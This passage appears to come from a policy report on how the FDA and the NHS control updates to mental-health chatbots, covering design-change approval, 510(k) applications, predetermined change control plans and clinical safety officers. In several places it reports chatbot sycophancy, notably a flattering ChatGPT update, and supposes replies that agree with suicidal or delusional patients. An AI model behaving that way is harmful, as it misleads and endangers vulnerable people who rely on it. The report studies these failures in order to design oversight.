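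Someone must then approve the change, but the rules leave the company to decide who. The old Part 820 required manufacturers to have procedures for reviewing and approving design changes before they took effect. Its formal design reviews had to include people from every function concerned, someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review, and "any specialists needed". ISO 13485 also requires the company to review and approve a change before making it, and calls for people from the relevant functions and other specialists at design reviews. Neither requires any of these people to be a clinician.

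A company that changed the therapy in a depression app without consulting a clinician would struggle to argue that the change needed no specialist. But consulting a psychologist at a review does not give the psychologist the power to block the change. The company could introduce sign-off without any change in the law by naming the psychologist in its own procedures as the person who must approve changes to clinical content. Sign-off would also leave evidence, because the company must keep records of its changes and show them to FDA investigators on request.

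Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to document its review of HH, the sycophantic update of April 2025, and name someone who approved the release. That person could still have trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, so the rules would not necessarily have prevented the release.

In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242 recalls (79%), the company had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

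This is good evidence that changes need testing, but it is old and is weaker evidence about approval. The analysis counted recalls, not changes, so it cannot show what share of changes went wrong. Software may also be in use for years, which gives its maker many more chances to add a defect after release than before. The figure also does not show who approved the faulty changes or whether a clinician would have noticed the defects. Many software faults, such as a wrong calculation or lost data, are easier for an engineer to find than for a clinician.

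### When a change needs a new application

A company can approve many changes to its device itself, but not those that matter most to patients. Most devices of low to moderate risk that need FDA review reach the market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. After the FDA clears the device, the maker must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use, and may not sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

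A company will probably also need a new 510(k) if it changes its software to make patients much safer or in response to reports of harm. This can make it harder to correct a dangerous fault quickly, though a correction that only restores the version the FDA cleared usually needs no application.

The 2017 guidance, which the FDA lists as final, takes the company through a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the company can usually document it and go ahead.
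2. Does it only return the software to the specification the FDA last cleared? Again, documentation is usually enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? Does it require a new or different safeguard against such harm? If the answer to either is yes, the company probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the company probably needs a new 510(k).

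The third question can be hard to answer, as two of the FDA's examples show. A hospital imaging system already printed enough information on each page to stop staff mixing up patients' results. Its maker then added the patient's details to every page. This strengthened a safeguard that already worked, so the third question gave no reason for a new application, though the company still had to consider the fourth. In the other example, the maker of an infusion pump replaced its single alarm for a blocked tube with two alarms that showed where the blockage was. The FDA considered the new alarms necessary to prevent serious harm, so that change did need an application. Both changes made a warning more informative, but only the pump's old safeguard had been inadequate.

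The guidance is strict about rare but serious failures. It says that companies often cannot estimate how likely a software fault is to hurt someone, and that they should then judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. A company whose chatbot might encourage a suicide could not dismiss the risk just because it had seen no such reply in a small trial. If a company has already concluded that a change could significantly affect safety, it still needs to submit an application even if the change passes its tests.

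The company must also compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not just the one it is replacing. Otherwise a series of small changes could make a device much worse without any of them seeming significant. Chatbots are vulnerable to this. Someone who compared HH only with its predecessor, GG, might have excused some of HH's flattery because GG was sycophantic too. Comparing HH with an older, less flattering version would have given them a better chance of seeing how far ChatGPT had drifted.

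The test is weak because the company applies it to its own changes. If the company decides that it does not need a new 510(k), it keeps its reasoning on file, and the FDA may see this only during an inspection or when the company submits its next application. The company saves time and money by deciding that a change is minor. Requiring a clinician to approve that decision might be a useful check, provided the clinician could also insist on an application.

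### Agreeing changes in advance

Requiring a new application for every significant update suits AI less well than products that change once every few years, because AI developers expect to retrain their models repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. The plan lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and the company can then make those changes without applying again.

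The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, states that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is optional. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. The company can already make smaller changes under its quality system.

In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA asks for the same three parts as in the December 2024 edition. The first, the description of modifications, lists what the company intends to change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so "improve the chatbot's empathy" would be much too vague. It also wants to know how often the company expects to make the changes and whether every user will get the same version.

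The second part, the modification protocol, describes the data and any retraining for each change, the tests and pass marks, and how the company will release the update and tell users about it. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together. Changes that test well individually can still cause problems when combined, as OpenAI suspected had happened with HH.

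#### What clinicians do in a plan

Clinicians can influence a PCCP without approving each update. If a company uses clinicians' judgements to decide what counts as a correct answer, the December 2024 edition suggests that the plan state how many took part, their qualifications, what information they saw and how the company resolved disagreements. It also suggests explaining how the company's analysis will account for differences between clinicians. OpenAI published some of this information about the clinicians who rated its October 2025 update, including how often they agreed, but not how it settled their disagreements.

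The FDA also asks what clinical considerations informed the pass marks. Clinicians who helped to set them could have a lasting influence, because the company would have to meet the same marks each time it made that change. A company with a PCCP has to decide before testing what score is acceptable, whereas OpenAI, which runs tests that grew out of clinicians' work, can decide after seeing the results whether to accept a lower score.

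However, the guidance doesn't require a human decision for each update. The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains and updates itself automatically, though it regards these as more complex and suggests that companies set firm limits on what can change. Under such a plan, the last human clinical judgement might come months before the update exists.

#### How a pass mark works

In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The company wants fewer false alarms, but the new version must still detect nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The plan limits how far detection can drop, and the company must show statistically, with a non-inferiority test, that any drop is smaller than that limit.

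The same method could apply to a chatbot that should recognise suicidal intent. Suppose the original version recognises a share $s_0$ of test cases, the new version recognises a share $s_1$, and the company tries each on its own set of $n$ conversations. If the plan allows a loss of at most $\delta$ and uses a one-sided 95% confidence limit, the new version passes when

$$s_1 - s_0 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{s_0(1-s_0) + s_1(1-s_1)}{n}} > -\delta$$

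The square-root term allows for chance. In an example with a margin of two percentage points, the original recognises 95% of cases and the new version 94.5%. With 1,000 conversations for each version, the true loss could plausibly be as large as 2.1 points, so the update fails. With 2,000 conversations each and the same results, the largest plausible loss is about 1.7 points, so the update passes.

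This puts the burden of proof on the company changing the software. The company could not meet it just by showing that a decline was not statistically significant, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Instant's emotional reliance score, because a small test can easily miss a real decline. Under a PCCP, a company that tested too little would have to keep the old version.

The company must also keep the test cases away from the people developing the model, or they could tune it to pass. As with a new 510(k), the company has to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version.

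#### What a plan cannot cover

Every change in a PCCP must keep the device within its intended use. Changes should generally also keep the device to the same patients and conditions, since the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device will be safe for a new group. A PCCP for a chatbot that treats depression therefore could not include changing it to treat psychosis.

A company can go beyond its plan by accident. In another version of the hospital warning software example, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The company would need a new application to advertise this, because the plan had no tests for predictions. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a tool that helps clinicians to assess skin lesions. The company could use its plan to extend the tool to more smartphone models if their cameras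 were good enough, but not to offer it directly to patients.

#### What happens when a change fails

If an update misses its pass mark, the company must record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the testing software. It cannot simply lower the pass mark, because changing the plan generally requires a new application.

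A company that releases the update anyway is probably breaking the law. The FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for a product that the company may not sell, and could seize it or go to court to stop sales. This gives the company a much stronger reason to comply than a promise in a blog post would. But the FDA does not check each update before release, so it depends on the company to run the tests honestly and keep proper records.

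Some faults will appear only after release. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies how they will monitor each version and whether they have criteria for rolling it back. It also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and may change, and then describing the changes the company makes. Such notice would have helped NEDA, which said it was never told about Tessa's generative upgrade.

### Two changes to a depression chatbot

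Suppose a company sells a chatbot on prescription to adults with depression, for use alongside their usual care, and the FDA has cleared it through a 510(k). The company uses a fixed, dated snapshot of another company's foundation model to generate the chatbot's replies. A separate filter looks for signs of suicidal intent. When it finds them, the app stops the conversation and shows a message with a crisis line number.

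#### A new crisis message

The company wants a better message that asks whether the person is safe and lets them call the crisis line with one tap.

Under its quality system, the company first checks that the message appears whenever the filter detects suicidal intent and that the button works on every supported phone. It then tests the message with people like its patients, perhaps including some who have been suicidal in the past. A psychologist would be an obvious reviewer for the wording, because a question that seems caring to an engineer might feel like an interrogation to someone in crisis. The company must approve the change, but no rule requires the psychologist to approve it.

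Whether the company also needs a new 510(k) depends largely on why it is making the change. If patients had harmed themselves because they read the old message and could not work out what to do, the old safeguard was inadequate. The new message would then resemble the infusion pump's alarms, and the company would probably have to apply. If the old message worked well and the button only made calling easier, the change would be closer to the extra details on the hospital printouts. If the new message also could not significantly affect how well the app did its clinical job, the company could document its reasoning and release it. Two honest companies might disagree about which of these cases applies.

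A PCCP could remove the uncertainty. The company could list changes to the crisis message in advance and specify that test users must reach the crisis line at least as reliably as before. If the new message passed, the company could release it without another application. But the company would have to specify in the plan what kind of change was allowed. Permission to improve the wording would not let the company stop showing the number and have the chatbot counsel the person instead.

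The FDA's rules are more flexible in an emergency. If the crisis line changed its number, the app would send people to a number that no longer worked. Correcting it would only return the app to its specification, so the company could probably make the fix as soon as it had done its own checks. A rule requiring clinicians to sign off on changes would need the same flexibility.

#### A new foundation model

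Six months later, the model's supplier announces that it will retire the snapshot. The app maker has to move to a newer model, even though it is happy with the old one and its patients haven't asked for any changes.

This time the company has to retest almost everything. The company's instructions were written for the old model, and the new one may respond to them differently. It may be better at CBT exercises but more likely to agree with a patient who says their family would be better off without them. The filter is separate from the model, but it may miss risks that emerge gradually from the new model's replies. A psychologist would be even more useful here than for the crisis message, because nobody can read every reply the new model might give.

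The company would almost certainly need a new 510(k) to replace the language model. The model composes the treatment, so replacing it could significantly affect how well the app works and create new risks. The FDA warns in its guidance that a complete rewrite of a device's core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the claims and risks stay the same, and switching to a different language model is at least as big a change.

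The company might point to another of the FDA's examples, in which the maker of a patient monitor had to adjust its software to work with an updated blood oxygen sensor from another manufacturer. The maker did not need to submit a new application, but the sensor's specifications had stayed the same, so the monitor still received the same kind of measurement. A new language model may answer any message differently, and the app maker has no specification that covers all of its answers.

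The company knew from the start that its supplier would one day retire the model, so a PCCP looks attractive, but the replacement did not exist when the FDA reviewed the app. The agency wants a plan to list specific changes, and its recommendations assume that the company can describe how it will retrain the model and with what data. An app maker that rents its model usually doesn't know either. It could offer to run the same thousands of test conversations on any replacement and have clinicians rate a sample of the replies. It is unclear from the guidance whether the FDA would accept that.

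If the FDA did accept such a plan and the new model failed, the company would have to keep the old one. It could do that only until the supplier retired the old model, perhaps within months, and might then have to withdraw the app. Refusing the change would protect patients from a worse chatbot but could leave them without one, and some might miss the app as badly as users missed GPT-4o.

If a company used an alias instead of a dated snapshot, the supplier could replace the model overnight, and the company would then be selling a device that neither it nor the FDA had approved. In practice, the company would need to use a fixed version or persuade the supplier to announce every change in advance.

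#### How much experience there is

The crisis message fits the FDA's system fairly well, but the new model is a much harder case. The guidance on PCCPs gives six examples, including software for ventilator settings and for checking feeding tubes on X-rays. A company can usually compare such software's output with a correct measurement or a known position. But a chatbot can give many good answers to the same message, and some bad ones may look good until several messages later. By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, so neither change had a precedent in such a device. That month, the FDA asked its advisers how it should regulate generative AI devices for mental health.

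## The FDA's attempts to fit change control to generative chatbots

Under the FDA's rules, a company must describe a change before testing and approving it. The maker of a generative chatbot often rents its model from a supplier, which may not explain its changes to the model. The FDA has asked outsiders several times how to deal with such products. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in general in November 2024. A year later the FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot for depression, and in August 2026 it published 26 questions about all kinds of generative AI devices. None of these exercises set any rules. In the meantime, the agency lets a few companies offer unauthorised devices to patients, including an AI service that delivers CBT by telephone.

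### An imaginary chatbot for depression

The committee had 11 members, of whom three were psychiatrists and one was a psychologist, according to the FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The FDA asked them about a patient with major depression who was sometimes tearful under stress and had always refused therapy, but was willing to try an app. A clinician would prescribe a chatbot built on a large language model for the patient to use alone at home.

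The FDA then asked what would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose people or offered it to young people. According to the FDA's minutes, the committee was more cautious about each of these changes.

| Version of the chatbot | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | Trials against something better than a waiting list, and strong monitoring after release |
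| Sold without a prescription to people already diagnosed | Use for mild depression only, a reliable check of the diagnosis, and evidence as good as for supervised use |
| Diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or get help when unsure |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
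| Prescribed to people aged 21 or under | Large trials in young people, strict limits on use and continuous oversight by a clinician |

The maker could drop the chatbot's prescription requirement without changing its replies. A clinician who approved only behaviour changes would not see that decision, even though it would remove the one clinician who knew the patient. The FDA probably would see it, because the maker would need a new application and could not use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which covers changes the FDA has agreed to in advance.

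For the prescribed version, the committee said a clinician should first examine the patient, partly to rule out other causes of the symptoms such as drug use or a metabolic illness, and agree a plan in case they got worse. The app should let the prescriber see how the patient was using it. Members also suggested that testing begin under clinicians' supervision. All these tasks concern individual patients, and the FDA's published summaries of the meeting record no proposal that a clinician approve the maker's updates.

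One member, the psychiatrist Omer Liran, asked how to stop companies from meeting a requirement for human oversight with too few people. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step into risky chats, replied that rules should require enough counsellors for the number of users. Sign-off could fail in the same way if a company named one busy psychologist to approve every change.

### How to monitor a product that keeps changing

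The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) had warned the committee that foundation models change quickly and may not themselves be medical devices. Members wanted strong monitoring for this reason. They worried about drift, a gradual change in how well a product performs, and about apps spreading into uses that the FDA had not reviewed. Several thought the label should give information about the foundation model, which would at least help a prescriber notice when the maker had switched to another.

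The summaries mention PCCPs only in connection with a talk by an FDA official, Gioia Guerrieri. They contain no advice on whether such a plan could work for a language model.

Wayne Goodman, another psychiatrist on the committee, asked how often a company should revalidate a system that changes continuously. No recorded answer included an interval. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, thought such systems were nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent organisations to share the monitoring. In reply to a similar question, Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, argued that developers should do the testing and the FDA should audit how they do it.

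Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen, who spoke as a member of the public, thought the FDA should examine drift before it authorised anything. He also warned that companies might shield themselves behind an authorisation, making it harder for people they had harmed to seek redress. This danger is greater if the product keeps changing, because the version that harmed someone may not be the one the FDA reviewed. An injured user would have to find out which version they had used, and a company that had not kept track of its supplier's updates might not know.

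Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT proposed that the FDA require companies to open their chatbots to outside testing. Researchers, clinicians and patients could then run simulated crises on the current version at any time, without waiting for the company to submit a change. This would be a useful check on companies' own results. But the testers would be working with a version that patients were already using, unless the company also gave them access before release.

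### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA published its questions in a paper on 18 August 2026. The agency stresses on the page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not even draft guidance. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA's discussion paper sorts what a device does by two measures of risk: how independently it acts, from giving information to acting unsupervised, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the device only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor"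 does not lower that risk.

The FDA is considering whether to treat devices for patients as riskier than the same devices for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. It would also look at whole conversations, because a chatbot might start by explaining how antidepressants work and, 20 messages later, advise someone to stop taking them.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify when a generative AI product counts as a device or how much testing each level of risk would require. So the FDA's paper would not bring ChatGPT under the agency's rules, however risky the chatbot's conversations are.

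#### Testing a chatbot as if it were a clinician

At the November 2025 meeting, Patricia Arean, a former official of the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested overseeing chatbots in roughly the way that clinicians earn their credentials. The paper develops a similar idea. Nobody can test a chatbot on every message it might receive, just as nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet, so the FDA would instead assess the device's competence in two stages.

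The first stage is benchmarking, which means running standard tests on the finished product. The tests would cover safety, clinical skill and whether the device works equally well for different people and phrasings. Some tests well suited to mental health would measure how long a device takes to recognise an emergency as a conversation develops, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether users can manipulate it emotionally into leaving its proper role. Refusing too often would also count against the device.

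The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five methods:

1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Let it produce answers in a working clinic but hide them, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

The first two methods work less well for therapy chatbots than for software that reads scans. What a patient writes next depends on what the chatbot has just said, so a hidden answer shows only how the chatbot would have handled one message. Actors can respond to the chatbot, so they should be better at revealing one that agrees with a delusion a little more with each reply.

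Many messages have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. Consensus may be hard to find, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in 2025 disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. The paper would also require the judges, including any that are language models, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, so OpenAI's automated graders would not qualify to judge OpenAI's own models.

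### Who would judge a change

According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the paper recognises that a device can change through its model, prompts, guardrails, user interface, retrieval (how the software looks things up) or orchestration (how it combines models and other tools). The list is broad enough to cover an update like Tessa's question-and-answer feature.

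The FDA has not decided who should approve each kind of change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from the company documenting a change in its own quality system to the company needing the FDA's authorisation first. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one way to handle changes that the company can anticipate. In one of its 26 questions, the FDA asks which changes companies should be able to keep within their own quality systems.

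If the maker of the depression chatbot edited one sentence so that the chatbot stopped interrupting chats about death, the edit could help grieving people but endanger suicidal ones. The company's own staff would decide whether the edit was acceptable under the lightest option, and FDA reviewers would decide under the strictest. The strictest option might also lead a company to put off many small improvements, because each one would need an application.

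Clinicians would help judge tests and, after release, help read samples of real conversations. The law firm WSGR reports that these reviewers would be independent and use criteria set beforehand. That is an improvement on Tessa's reviewers, who had no written criteria. The clinicians would need a sample weighted towards crises, though, because crises are rare. None of the options the law firms describe would let a clinician block an update.

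The FDA is also considering repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever something important changes, such as the underlying model. It asks whether software could do some of the monitoring and, if so, how to evaluate that software. The manufacturer would be responsible for monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, although hospitals, clinicians and insurers might have a role.

Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the existing rules are difficult to rely on because they require a company to retest its software when it changes the design, but a generative device can get worse without any distinct change. For example, if teenagers adopt a new slang term for suicide, a filter that does not recognise it will miss more people each month, even though nobody has changed the software and there is no update for a clinician to approve. Lenz also notes that a company should derive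 its pass marks from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write one for a device whose output varies.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before authorising it if the company promises to monitor it closely afterwards.

Innolitics, which helps companies get medical software through the FDA, strongly supports this policy. It argues that a trial tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product does and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm's clients would save money under the policy, but its argument about versions is good, because the supplier may have retired the tested model by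 the time a long trial ends.

Others had already taken the opposite position at the November 2025 meeting. Abrams complained that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Zuckerman wanted randomised trials and thought a 510(k) was unsuitable for these devices. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. She called for controlled research, human oversight and strong monitoring after release.

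Sneha Dave, director of the patient group Generation Patient, went further and asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices, because many young people with chronic illnesses rely on them for support. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, took the opposite position, arguing that wellness products like Ash carry little risk and that existing rules address it. Stephen Schueller, speaking for the Society for Digital Mental Health, asked for clear procedures for model updates, scaled to the risk.

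Monitoring cannot entirely replace a trial. Many people with depression would improve without the chatbot, so a company that only watches its own users can't tell how much it helped. Monitoring for suicide also reveals a problem only after some users have come to harm. A sensible compromise would be a controlled trial to show that the treatment works, then a fixed set of safety tests before each update. The FDA may not go as far as Innolitics hopes. Lenz notes that the agency has offered to accept less evidence beforehand in return for monitoring, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

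A decision could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue its main guidance until years later. The first PCCPs appeared in 2020, before Congress had provided for them. A company that persuades the FDA to accept a PCCP for a generative chatbot could therefore set a precedent before any guidance exists.

### Treating patients without authorisation

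By November 2025, the FDA had authorised no AI device for mental health, and by September 2026 it had apparently still authorised none that used generative AI. Outside mental health, it had cleared at least one device containing a language model. Innolitics reports that UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to talk to patients while a fixed protocol determines the medical part. An update to the model could make UpDoc harder to understand, but should not alter the protocol. Therapy is harder to separate in this way because the conversation is the treatment, so an update to the model could change the treatment.

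Under an FDA pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices, while they collect and share data on how their devices perform, according to the FDA's announcement. The pilot applies to devices offered through ACCESS, a new payment model in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The FDA's page on the pilot lists depression and anxiety among the conditions covered.

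Four companies had joined the pilot by September 2026, and the FDA plans to take up to 40, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Two of them, Limbic and SonderMind, work in mental health. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides CBT over the phone with an AI voice agent. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes Unpacked as probably the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge under such a pilot.

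A clinician remains responsible for each patient who uses Unpacked, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. This gives patients more protection than ChatGPT users have, but it doesn't necessarily give the clinician a say over the next version of the software.

The pilot also weakens one of the FDA's usual controls on changes. A company normally has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, but an unauthorised device has no cleared version. The FDA works out with each company which requirements to relax, so it could ask the company to set a baseline version at the start and report every change of model. Otherwise the data will be hard to interpret, because a good result over 12 months might combine excellent results from the first model with worse ones from its replacement.

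### Changes made by the model's supplier

A PCCP must specify changes in advance, but a chatbot's maker may know only that its supplier will replace the model at some point. The discussion paper asks how device makers should detect and respond to such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls.

The most useful contract would keep the chatbot on a fixed version and require the supplier to give long notice before retiring that version. It would also have to cover the supplier's filters and hidden instructions. A large hospital group might get such terms, but a small app company probably could not.

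The FDA has also suggested a master file for foundation models. The supplier would give the agency confidential information about a model, and device makers could refer to that information in their applications without seeing it. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's training data, its guardrails, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any use, and device makers would still have to prove their own products safe.

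A promise of notice would help the device maker more than anything else in the file. But the scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose. Innolitics thinks some might join to attract healthcare customers, though this may appeal less to a supplier whose main product is a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people.

A company can also look for changes that nobody has announced. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running the same tests every night would be enough. Suppose a company runs 200 difficult conversations a night, the chatbot normally fails 2% of them at random, and ten or more failures set off an alarm. There would be a false alarm about once every four and a half months. If an update doubled the failure rate to 4%, the alarm would have a 28% chance of going off on the first night and about a 90% chance within a week:

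$$1 - (1 - 0.28)^7 \approx 0.90$$

That is fast enough to limit the harm from a moderately worse model, and the tests would detect a disastrous one at once. But patients would already have been talking to the new version, so the tests can justify a rollback but cannot replace approval.

The FDA could solve more of the problem by accepting plans that specify the tests, including clinicians' ratings, without specifying the change itself. This would fit the idea of assessing competence. When a clinic replaces a therapist, it checks that the new one has passed the same examinations and then supervises them for a while, but it does not need to know how their brain differs from the previous therapist's.

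The weakness is that the company would have written the tests with the old model's faults in mind. HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's safety tests because none of them measured flattery. A new model could likewise pass every test in the plan and still be dangerous in a way nobody had considered. A clinician's sign-off would help if the clinician could talk to the new model freely and refuse it for a fault the plan didn't cover. The FDA would have to allow for such refusals.

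A company can avoid depending on a supplier by holding the model's weights itself, whether it trained the model or downloaded one that the developer had released. The model would then change only when the company changed it, and the company could describe each change in a plan. The company would have to pay for computers and for people to maintain the model, and its patients would get improvements only when it made them. Slingshot AI has worked on its own foundation model for psychology, so it may be better placed than most to offer the FDA such a plan. But it sells Ash as a wellness product and has argued that the FDA should leave such products largely alone.

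## The NHS rule that a clinician must sign a safety case

The rules for software in England's National Health Service (NHS) come closer to letting a clinician block a chatbot update than any option the FDA has discussed. Two standards dating from 2009 require a registered clinician, called a Clinical Safety Officer, to approve the documents that explain why a product is safe enough for patients. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the product and DCB0160 to the NHS organisation that uses it, and both apply again when the product changes. But most NHS organisations lack these documents for most of their software, and executives, not the officer, decide whether to go ahead.

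### What the officer approves

The officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. A psychiatrist, pharmacist or nurse could do the job. The organisation decides whose experience is suitable, so a clinician who had never treated an eating disorder might approve a chatbot like Tessa.

The officer relies on a hazard log, which lists the ways a product could harm patients, the safeguards against each one and the risk that remains. The organisation scores every hazard for severity and likelihood. The severity scale in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, a safety case report for software that handles referrals from the 111 helpline, includes psychological harm. These are the categories that matter most for a chatbot:

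| Harm | To one person | To several people |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor psychological upset | Minor | Significant |

Likelihood also has five levels, from very low to very high, and a grid combines the two scores into a rating from 1 to 5. In the grid suggested in the standards' guidance, one death with a very low likelihood rates 2, which an organisation can accept if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit. Several deaths with the same likelihood rate 3, which it should accept only if further reduction is impractical. Someone therefore has to decide whether a chatbot that might encourage suicide threatens one person or several. "Several" seems the better answer because every patient talks to the same version, although the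 lower rating for one death makes the product easier to approve.

Likelihood is just as awkward. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000. A service with 20,000 conversations a year would have an 86% chance of at least one such answer:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

An officer could honestly score this hazard as very low or very high, depending on whether the score covers one conversation or a year.

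The clinical safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this with assuming that a product is safe because its maker followed certain technical standards. The officer approves the clinical safety case report, which summarises the case, along with the hazard log and the risk management plan.

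Approving the report is a slightly different decision from permitting a release. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, asked NHS England who was responsible for what. According to HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), a hospital's officer is accountable for "articulating the risk", and executives then decide whether to proceed. An officer could approve an accurate report of a serious risk, and the executives could accept that risk. If the officer refused to approve the report, the executives would lack a document they are supposed to have before patients use the product. Some of HSSIB's interviewees called this division of responsibility a grey area.

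### What happens when the product changes

A company must reassess the risks whenever it changes its product, and issue a new safety case report if the change alters the clinical risk. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the NHS organisation must consider the risks of using the product in its own service, and again when it updates the product or stops using it. An NHS organisation that retired a chatbot would therefore have to think about the patients who relied on it, which no rule required of OpenAI when it withdrew GPT-4o. But the company that makes the product judges for itself whether a change alters the risk, much as an American device maker judges whether it needs a new application.

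NHS England is reviewing both standards. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not deal adequately with AI. It also gives the spread of small, continuous updates as a reason for the review. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants wanted the rules to remain mandatory and widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

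The new versions will probably have more legal force. The law still requires NHS bodies only to "have regard to" the present standards, although the standard NHS contract also requires them. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require both NHS bodies and their suppliers to comply. HSSIB reports that the present versions lapse after July 2027 and that penalties may follow, but it could not find out who would check compliance.

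### A chatbot in a talking-therapy service

The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using an AI Chatbot to ease staff shortages and improve patient care* (2024) describes how one unnamed NHS trust, an organisation that runs local health services, adopted a mental health chatbot. Therapists were spending much of patients' first appointments gathering basic information. The chatbot, which makes no clinical decisions itself, collects this information beforehand, choosing each question based on the previous answers. The clinician then uses it to help decide which therapy would suit the patient.

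A project manager in the trust's digital team led the checks and reviewed the developer's evidence that the chatbot worked. Under the trust's usual process, the digital team also asks the therapy team why they want the product and sends the developer a questionnaire about security and standards. The digital team checks whether the product is a medical device and looks at the developer's data protection and cyber security certificates. It relies heavily on a national assessment form that covers clinical safety among other subjects. The Digital Senior Management Team and the Digital Group make the final decision.

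The project manager expects a good developer to have a safety case and a hazard log. The case study does not mention a Clinical Safety Officer or the trust's own safety case, although DCB0160 calls for both. The trust may have had them, but other trusts meant to learn from the case study could read it without finding out that a clinician had to approve anything.

The trust needs its own safety case because some hazards come from the service, not the software. Suppose a patient tells the chatbot on a Friday night that they plan to kill themselves, and nobody reads their answers until their appointment three weeks later. The developer can make the chatbot show a crisis number, but only the trust can arrange for staff to respond to alerts at weekends. The trust's officer would be responsible for making sure that someone had considered this risk.

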